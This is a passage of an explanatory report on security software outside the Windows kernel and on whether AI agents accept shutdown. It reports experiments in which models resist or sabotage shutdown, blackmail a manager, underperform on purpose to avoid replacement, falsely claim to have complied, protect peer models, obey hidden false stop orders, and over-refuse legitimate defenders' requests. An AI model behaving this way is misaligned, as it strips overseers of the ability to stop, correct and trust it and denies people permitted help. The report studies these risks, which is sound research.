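The project has since moved on. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the platform was generally available on Windows 11. Eight companies have said when their products will use it:

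| Company | Product | Planned release |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | EDRF | First half of 2027 |
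| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Cimpanu expects most of these products to rely far less on kernel drivers, but not to give them up. Alex Ionescu, who criticized Vista's protected processes and is now CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has.

The first release covers files, running programs, Windows' settings database and the objects that Windows uses to represent things such as open files. Microsoft's announcement doesn't list network traffic. Watkiss, a Sophos employee, writes in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* that in 2024 the company used two of its five drivers to monitor and filter this traffic. A vendor that wants to keep doing so may have to keep the drivers too.

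### What a guard loses outside the kernel

The argument for running security software outside the kernel is that a fault there does less damage. Anscombe thinks the July 2024 outage would probably have been far less severe if the part of Falcon that failed had run outside the kernel. This is hard to dispute, since the invalid memory read would then have crashed only that program and left Windows running.

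The argument for keeping security software in the kernel is that it is easier to stop when it runs outside. Jeff Tang, an independent consultant on Windows security, told Geller that such software is "on the same level as the thing you're trying to monitor", so malware has as good a chance of stopping it as it has of stopping the malware. Soon after the outage, Microsoft named tamper resistance as one of the benefits of a kernel driver and reduced resilience as a drawback.

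Tang's description best fits a program that has to defend itself without help, such as Datto's EDR program. Protected services also run outside the kernel, but the kernel protects them, although Watkiss points out that this protection is incomplete. Intruders can still uninstall the product or alter its files and settings unless the product guards these itself, as Sophos does with a kernel driver. If vendors gave up their early-launch drivers too, Windows would need another way to determine which programs qualify for protection.

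An intruder who installs a flawed driver can stop even a protected service, so a product without its own driver is at a disadvantage. But a driver often doesn't protect a product either. In the ransomware cases that Cisco Talos handled in 2024, attackers who tried to disable the security software usually succeeded. Vendors that moved their products out of the kernel would therefore lose some resistance to being shut down, but that resistance is already unreliable. The move might also eventually make other companies' customers safer, because some of the flawed drivers that attackers use came from security vendors.

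Another objection to moving security software out of the kernel is speed. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches and consults on the design of Windows, told Geller that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while software outside the kernel is notified only after the program has started. By then, a short-lived program might have done its damage. Microsoft's new platform partly addresses this by letting Windows block an action on the product's behalf. Yosifovich also warned that requests from outside the kernel take longer. Anscombe fears that if customers notice the delay, they may start turning features off, which would weaken their protection.

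Moving protective software out of the kernel also doesn't prevent harm when the software works normally but makes a bad decision. In January 2023, Microsoft Defender received a faulty detection rule and deleted shortcuts from customers' computers, as Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (2023) describes. Only customers who had set the rule to block suspicious activity lost shortcuts. Any program that can delete malware can also delete the wrong thing, wherever it runs, so staged releases are still necessary.

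### Partly inside and partly outside

Apple has already moved security products out of the kernel on the Mac. According to Watkiss, it introduced the replacement functions a year before making them compulsory, and the next major version of macOS shut every vendor out of the kernel. Sophos moved more slowly on Linux. It replaced a kernel driver for scanning files with a standard Linux feature, but had to support both for a time because some versions of Linux adopted the feature later than others.

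Windows seems likely to follow the Linux pattern. The platform's general release is for Windows 11, and vendors still have customers on older versions. Anscombe expects some products to run inside the kernel, others outside it, and some partly in both while their developers move the easier features first. He told Geller that there will always be some feature that is complicated to move. Insurers could speed up the move by charging lower premiums for the use of products that are less likely to interrupt a business.

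How Microsoft designs the new platform to fail will matter too. If a security product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to get the computer working again. This favours failing safe, which is understandable after July 2024. But if recovery leaves the product switched off, intruders will have a reason to make it look faulty. Watkiss, who recognised both dangers in 2024, wanted Windows to let only the security product itself waive its protection, but with "some provision for removal of the security product by other means if necessary".

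When a security product runs partly in the kernel and partly outside it, what each part does matters more than the number of drivers. The July 2024 crash happened because a kernel driver read a rule file that CrowdStrike updated often. A vendor could avoid a repeat by keeping only a small, rarely changed driver in the kernel and reading new rules outside it, where a mistake would crash only one program. If the vendor added new features outside the kernel but left the old driver to read the rules, customers would still depend on the vendor's testing to keep their computers running. A council choosing a product in 2027 should ask which part reads the daily updates, and what its technician can do with the repair tools if that part fails.

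## Whether AI agents accept being shut down

The programs described so far resist being stopped because somebody built them to. Microsoft wrote the rule that keeps an administrator from ending a protected service, and Sophos chose which commands its tamper protection would block. An AI agent may resist even though nobody designed it to. These agents are language models, trained on large amounts of text and connected to tools such as a command line or an email account so they can carry out tasks in many steps. Stopping an agent halfway through leaves its task unfinished, and in experiments some agents have carried on after being told to stop or interfered with the means of stopping them.

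### A specified feature and an unplanned behaviour

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under their broader definition, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and stays correctable as it changes.

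*Shutdown resistance* is behaviour by an AI system that prevents, delays or undermines its own shutdown. An agent can fall short of corrigibility without openly resisting. If it persuades its operator that everything is fine, the operator may never order a shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed a narrower definition, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise does its job competently. The last condition rules out the easy solution of an agent that does nothing. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because people might be glad if an agent about to do great harm encouraged them to shut it down.

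Owners can read in the vendor's instructions which actions tamper protection blocks and the authorised way to stop the software. Shutdown resistance that nobody planned is undocumented, so researchers have to discover it by testing, and a small change in the test may change the result.

The usual explanation for such resistance is that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. On this view, a task is enough to make an agent resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respecting what people want. Staying on might help it fetch the coffee but go against people's wishes, so the argument doesn't establish what the agent will do until someone specifies how it weighs its goals.

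### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that aims to benefit a human has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much the human would value it. It can bypass the switch and act, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and giving the human a chance to press the switch.

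Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20, while being stopped is worth 0. The human is well informed and presses the switch only if the action would be bad. The expected values are:

- Acting regardless: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Deferring: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Switching itself off: 0

Deferring is worth 2 more than acting regardless because the human prevents the bad outcome, a loss of 20 that would otherwise happen one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

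The robot gains from deferring only if it is uncertain about the action's value. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, a perfect overseer would add nothing. An overseer who wrongly pressed the switch one time in 20 would reduce the value of deferring to 9.5, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

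### When some of the overseers are impostors

In the game, the robot serves the person at the switch. The following variation, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from the paper, drops that assumption.

Suppose a share *q* of overseers are impostors who always press stop, whether or not the action is good. Deferring still yields 9 with a genuine overseer but 0 with an impostor, so its expected value is 9(1 − *q*). This falls below 7, the value of acting regardless, once *q* exceeds about 22%. An agent whose only goal is to benefit its owner can therefore lose its reason to obey a stop order just because it doubts who is giving it.

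The threshold is lower if an impostor's order does further harm, as when an intruder shuts down an agent that is guarding a system. If each such shutdown does 10 units of harm, deferring yields 9 − 19*q*, and the agent has a reason to bypass the switch once *q* exceeds about 11%.

Checking the overseer's identity can restore the agent's reason to defer. Suppose that 40% of overseers are impostors and that a check exposes nine in ten of them without rejecting any genuine overseers. The agent defers to everyone who passes and goes ahead with its action when the check exposes an impostor. Its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.36 × 7 + 0.04 × 0, or about 7.9. Without the check, deferring to everyone would yield only 5.4.

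This does not mean that an agent should disable its switch when it suspects an impostor. If it did so at *q* = 30%, it would also shut out the genuine overseers, who are still the majority. It might also have overestimated *q* or how well it can judge the action. An owner may reasonably prefer an agent that stops for anyone, and rely on other safeguards to keep impostors away from the switch.

The original paper assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed those assumptions and showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. The result covers any pattern of irrational human decisions, including always pressing stop. But the game describes what an ideally rational agent would do, and nobody has shown that today's language models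 make this calculation.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known experiments on shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model had to request and solve simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and continue.

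According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

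Yet Schlatter and colleagues also report that one model interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* also identifies this model as Grok 4, and reports that its rate rose from 93% to 97% after the researchers strengthened their instructions.

The placement of the instruction probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 97%. Developers put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which a model receives before the user's first message and is generally supposed to treat as more authoritative. Schlatter and colleagues expected the models to obey an instruction there at least as often as one in the user's message, but the models were consistently less likely to obey it. This matters in practice because a company that deploys an agent would naturally put a rule about shutdown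 in the system prompt.

### Whether unclear instructions explain it

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the models had received conflicting instructions. The user had asked for the maths problems and also for the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. They rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, which counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

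| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come and it should allow it | 84% |
| That shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the order came after the task was finished | 100% |

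If the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of deletion should have had some effect, but it had none. The last row also fits DeepMind's explanation, since a finished task no longer conflicts with the shutdown. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

DeepMind's researchers also read Gemini's written reasoning. In many of the runs where it failed to comply, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the experiment shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gives little evidence that a model has an agenda of its own. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

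A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers training in AI safety, repeated both experiments with o4-mini. The model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs that used Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test, and in none of 100 runs that used DeepMind's wording. This is useful confirmation from someone outside both teams, but it covers one model, and zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

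Palisade's researchers agreed with much of DeepMind's reply. They had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they also thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task. But they didn't think ambiguity explained everything. Some models had interfered even when the instructions gave shutdown the highest priority, and ambiguity doesn't explain why moving an instruction to the system prompt made it less effective. Giving the models harder maths problems also made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that they resisted because the task was so easy that it looked like a trick. The researchers added that some wording can be found to remove almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

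The remaining disagreement in the public debate is about how worrying it is when a model resists shutdown in order to finish a task. One side thinks this is fairly manageable, because the goal comes from the user, who can also tell the model that stopping comes first. The other side replies that this is the old argument about a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It also argues that developers train agents to complete long tasks, and that nobody can write an exception for every harmful shortcut that might help an agent do so.

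Thorstad is sceptical that these results support fears of catastrophe. The experiment used one task, a maths quiz in which nothing harmful could happen. Most of the models seldom resisted, and clearer instructions reduced resistance. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but they are less reassuring to someone who wants an agent to stop when told, since people often give unclear instructions.

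### Whose interest the agent protects

In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 could read fictional company emails revealing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. This looks more like self-protection than an attempt to finish maths problems. But a review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), points out that the scenario gave the model no way to preserve its goal except harmful action, so the model may just have been solving the problem the scenario posed. The review concludes that such tests can't yet distinguish self-preservation from behaviour that the scenario triggers.

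Newer work tries to separate them by changing one thing at a time. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own error. It counts any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the agent's reason.

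The agents behaved this way in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person never got the outcome they needed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its older Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 64%. Anthropic's models also differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest. An owner therefore can't infer much about an agent from its developer.

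Haiku's high rate needs some qualification because in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay, since the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. Many owners would rather have an agent ask again than delete itself by mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is harder to excuse, since it acted covertly in 55% of its cases and nearly nine in ten of them blocked the outcome.

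Some of the results do suggest self-protection:

- When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%.
- Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence.

Other results suggest that agents resist to protect the task or the people who depend on it. Agents resisted an order to uninstall themselves and delete their memory in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. A conscientious employee might also hesitate to delete those notes. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, agents cited the task less often as a reason to resist, but did not cite their own fate any less often.

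DeepMind's explanation therefore seems right for some cases and incomplete for others. Clearer priorities and a backup plan should help when an agent resists shutdown because its task would go unfinished. They will probably help less when an agent cites its own deletion as the reason, but its owner can pause or restrict it instead of deleting it.

The agents' messages were also unreliable evidence of their actions. In 35% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. An owner who read only the conversation would have thought the agent was complying. The owner needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter, which is a form of tamper evidence.

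Making shutdown the default also helps. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82% of its cases of self-preservation. When the step was scheduled to go ahead unless the agent interfered, it blocked the outcome in fewer than half. The scheduled version gave agents a reason to intervene, and some cancelled the job.

The scenarios are artificial. Another language model played every person and stayed silent after handing over the decision, whereas a real manager would probably ask why the agent was still running. The researchers could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them identified almost every episode as a test. Both still showed self-preservation, and telling agents outright that the scenario was an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%.

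### Models that protect other models

An agent may also have to shut down another agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), dated 1 April, describes a study of this by researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. They gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held the other model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent that, but it could read about its past dealings with the other model, its "peer".

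All seven models in the original study protected the peer at least sometimes. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), the version presented at a machine learning conference, added an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, which behaved similarly.

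The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it didn't. The researchers worry most about companies that use one model to supervise another, because a supervisor that protects its peers may not report their failures.

The strongest challenge to experiments of this kind came from Google DeepMind the month before. Its researchers found that the blackmail and sabotage reported earlier depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, which companies almost never use, the behaviour nearly disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers this objection, but the prompts did describe the model's relationship with its peer,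 and a model given a story about a trusted partner facing deletion may continue it in the obvious way.

Song said that her team didn't know why the models behaved as they did. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of human loyalty in the training data, and safety training that made a rule against causing harm too broad. The researchers also suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" in a blog post quoted in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026).

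Zhang and colleagues' results make solidarity look less likely as a general explanation. Agents resisted a cost cut in 64% of episodes when it would remove an ordinary tool, compared with 51% when it would remove the agent itself, and loyalty is not a plausible reason to protect a tool. In another test, agents labelled data for a deception detector. They favoured themselves over their peers, mislabelling more of the data when the detector would monitor them than when it would monitor a peer or a human employee (21% against 7%). The two studies used different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't rule out special treatment of peers. But an experiment on peer protection needs to test an ordinary tool in the peer's place to show that the peer matters.

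In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios about shutting down a related agent, 70% of the cases of self-preservation involved direct interference. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on one agent to stop another should have a way to stop it that depends on neither agent.

### Stop orders that an agent can check

In most of these experiments, the agent has to guess whether a stop order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let the model ask a separate program to verify the order's digital signature before deciding what to do. They took recorded sessions of agents working on software tasks, inserted a stop order at various points and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions.

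With the check available, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of orders on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. In an earlier version without signatures, most models did much worse. The researchers also hid false stop orders in files and other data that the agents read while working, again without a check. The right response to these orders was to carry on.

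| Model | Failed to stop, no check | Failed to stop, with a check | Stopped for a hidden false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

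All the figures in the table come from Terminal-Bench 2. Without a check, the models that obeyed genuine orders most reliably were mostly the ones most easily fooled by false orders. Qwen ignored every false order, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek was the only model to do fairly well on both counts. These results show the impostor problem from the off-switch game in practice. The check reduced the problem as the arithmetic suggests, but the researchers didn't test whether it would also have kept agents from obeying the hidden orders.

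When models failed to stop on Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason they gave was doubt about the sender. This accounted for 38.6% of such responses, most of them from Qwen, and few of those responses had used the check. Other responses put the task first or wanted to hand in work that was nearly finished. Kimi took a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an order to stop. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. A better signature wouldn't prevent these failures, though they made up less than 1% of all the orders in those sessions.

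Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey only about 1% of signed orders in this test, yet it had the highest rate of self-preservation in Zhang and colleagues' study. Biyani and colleagues gave the model a direct order and a list of possible replies, while Zhang and colleagues let it decide its own future, often when it could be deleted and nobody was watching. An owner who wants an agent to stop should therefore order it to stop rather than ask it whether stopping is a good idea.

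Even the low rates are limited evidence, because Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's reply but didn't shut anything down, and they couldn't detect an agent that avoids shutdown by keeping its operator from ordering it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models are meant to follow a chain of command and not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's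 Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it tells the company's model, Claude, to be "broadly safe" before anything else, meaning that people must be able to oversee AI during this period of its development. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong and may say so, as a conscientious objector would. But it should not use illegitimate means, such as deception or sabotage, to prevent someone with the proper authority from stopping an action or pausing the model entirely. The constitution acknowledges that this can conflict with good values, since a model might be confident that the action it has to abandon would help people.

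Safety researchers disagree about which approach is better. Some prefer models that mainly follow instructions, because a model with its own long-term aims for the world might try to get around human control to achieve them. Others prefer to give a model values, because perfect obedience is dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders, such as someone who has taken over the developer. OpenAI's October revision emphasises judgement, which has probably narrowed the difference between the two companies.

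These documents state what the companies want, but a model may still behave differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to shut down a peer, which shows how a principle can have side effects. Kahn notes that Anthropic tells Claude in the constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is serious. However, Anthropic never asks Claude in that document to protect other models.

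The constitution's rule also applies only to people with the proper authority, so a model has to judge who has it. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5, an Anthropic model, failed to comply with 23% of unsigned stop orders but complied with every signed one. It may have been cautious about orders from strangers, which an owner would want if the stranger were an intruder. But an owner who couldn't sign the order would have needed another way to stop the model almost a quarter of the time.

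## What the software record suggests for AI agents that guard systems

A *protective agent* is an AI agent whose task is to defend a system, a network or other agents. Several companies released such products in 2026. If someone stops an agent that guards a network by mistake, they may let an intruder in, whereas stopping a writing assistant loses only a little work. Endpoint protection vendors have spent years deciding how their software should respond to an order to stop. How much of their experience applies to protective agents depends on what the new products can do and who controls them.

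### Protective agents on sale in 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft introduced Project Perception, a team of AI agents for security departments. Red agents look for ways into the customer's own systems, blue agents investigate alerts, and green agents recommend repairs or carry them out. In *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, Montenegro (2026) argued at the launch that the product's value lay in autonomous action, but that Microsoft still kept a person involved in that part.

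*Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), an article on a United Nations University website, summarises the controls that Microsoft had documented by August. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, and the customer assigns roles that determine who can deploy or configure it. A user can read an agent's reasoning, approve or reject its recommendations, suggest an alternative, or stop the whole session. High-impact actions can require a person's approval first.

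On 19 October Microsoft added Guardian Agents, which watch other AI agents. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented the new features as a way to contain the risk that agents pose. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, reports that Microsoft gives each agent on a customer's systems a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. When the score changes, the Guardian Agents investigate and can either recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people keep control of the policy and the approval rules. A related feature restricts a risky agent in steps, so the agent might first lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval, and finally be disconnected or stopped.

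In three months, Microsoft went from keeping a person involved in autonomous action to offering agents that can contain another agent without human involvement. UNU's summary of the stop control predates the Guardian Agents, so it doesn't show whether the same control works on them. The wider product, now called Microsoft Perception, became generally available in November. In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) lists four blue agents and a reconnaissance agent in that release, so the status of the Guardian Agents is unclear.

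Microsoft promises on its product page that Perception's agents have only the access they need, ask for approval before critical actions, and record everything they do. In August, when the preview was only days old, UNU pointed out that Microsoft had not yet published any record of how such controls perform when an agent is wrong or someone has manipulated it.

Bitdefender's AI Guardian, a free tool for the Mac, also guards against other agents. *'The agent itself has become its own entity to secure'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the tool gives a verdict on an agent's action before the agent carries it out. It is meant to block tampered tools, unauthorised use of passwords, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anyone considering the tool should find out whether stopping it would leave the other agents unchecked or unable to act until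 it runs again.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that the security company Blackpoint Cyber sells an agent that contains threats to accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google's office software by itself when its confidence is high. Such an agent needs very few false alarms. If a town council has 500 logins a day and the agent wrongly blocks one harmless login in a thousand, it will lock out an innocent person about every two days. A colleague could restore access in minutes, unless the person locked out was the only technician.

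### Deciding what an agent may do alone

An AI agent that guards a system has authority only if someone entitled to act has delegated it. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes recording these delegations in a table, with a row for each security workflow in which a mistake would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse. Each row lists how independently the AI may carry out each kind of action, who is accountable for it, and where a person can approve, override or undo what the AI does. It also lists what harm remains possible, which events would reopen the decision, and when the row expires.

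Zeltser describes five levels of independence for AI agents, adapted from those for self-driving cars. At the lowest, a person does all the work, and at the highest, the AI acts alone and people audit it afterwards. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. A single level for the whole agent would therefore be too strict for reading or too lax for deleting.

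For an agent that responds to suspected intrusions, the council's decisions might look like this (the entries are only an illustration):

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Disconnect one laptop from the network | Yes, in minutes | Act alone and notify the technician |
| Disable a staff account | Yes, if another administrator can still log in | Act alone, except on administrators' accounts |
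| Erase a laptop | No | Recommend only |

The technician would answer for all four, and the permissions might lapse at the end of March unless the council renewed them.

Zeltser says the organisation has to enforce each row of the table through the software's permission settings, or through a manual check where the software can't enforce it. Many organisations haven't made these decisions. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, 39% reported using generative AI for security work informally with no policy, while 41% used it under a strict policy. The scheme is one practitioner's proposal and hasn't been tested in a trial, but its main distinction, between actions that people can reverse and those they can't, is sensible.

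### An argument from endpoint protection

Endpoint protection vendors ask for more than an administrator's account before their software will stop. The same reasoning seems to apply to protective agents:

1. Protective agents also take orders through accounts that attackers can steal.
2. An agent that obeys every such account will therefore obey some attackers.
3. So a protective agent should stop only when someone supplies proof that a stolen account doesn't provide.

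Companies deploy these agents with identities and permissions much like those of staff. The first step follows from that, and the second follows from the first.

The conclusion leaves open who or what should check the proof. In Windows, a few lines of code can do it by comparing a password or a signature with a stored value. If an owner simply tells an AI agent to make sure that stop orders are genuine, a language model does the checking, and it works very differently from that code.

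### Where the comparison breaks

A password check gives the same answer whatever else is happening on the computer. An agent may weigh a request against everything it has read, including the time of night, the sender's tone and the state of its task. This could help it notice a theft that a password check would miss. It also means that the agent may obey an order one day and refuse the same order from the same person the next, and the owner can't use the manual to predict which it will do.

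An intruder can try to persuade an AI agent to stop, which wouldn't work on Sophos's password prompt. In the tests of signed and unsigned stop orders, several models obeyed false stop orders hidden in material they were reading. A protective agent is especially exposed to this trick because its job is to read what attackers write, such as phishing emails and malicious code.

The agent may also start to treat more things as threats. Suppose the council's agent mistakes a large overnight backup for ransomware and starts disconnecting computers. The technician logs in from home at three in the morning and tries to stop it. An unusual login followed by an attempt to disable security looks much like an intrusion, so the agent disables the technician's account. Each of the agent's steps falls within its ordinary duties and requires no wish to survive. Ordinary tamper protection could refuse the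 technician's command, but it would not look for other ways to keep the technician out.

That story is hypothetical. The shutdown experiments mostly used maths problems, office decisions and software work, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that guard systems. But the danger grows with the agent's powers. A fixed program resists in the ways its maker wrote down, while an agent with tools for locking accounts and isolating machines could use any of those tools against its owner.

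### How models judge a claim of authority

People who give orders to a language model usually establish their authority by stating it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to such statements in 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals.

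Saying that the request was authorised did not help:

| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| No statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| The same tasks with the statement removed | 13.7% |
| Attackers' vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", without a statement | 28.7% |
| Attackers' vocabulary with a statement | 50.0% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The statement may signal that a request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who want help with an attack often claim to be security researchers. In either case, giving an explanation would make an honest defender look more suspicious.

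The figures need some caution. People may be more likely to mention their authority when they ask for something that sounds dangerous, so the apparent danger rather than the statement could explain the higher refusal rate. Removing the statement tests this, and refusals did fall. But Campbell and colleagues describe rewording the requests that models had refused. If they retried only those, the refusal rate could not have risen, so chance may explain part of the drop. The published percentages also imply that little more than a hundred requests contained a statement of authorisation and only about ten combined it with attackers' vocabulary, so the 50% figure is very uncertain.

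Another result supports the general finding without relying on that small group. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.827. One that used only the presence of attackers' vocabulary or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. So the models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and defenders' requests often resemble harmful ones. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

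The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge better. The students were also asking for help, not ordering an agent to stop. Even a perfect model would have a problem, because anyone can type "I am authorised", and an intruder has good reason to. To avoid being fooled, the model would have to distrust that claim, and it might then turn away its owner.

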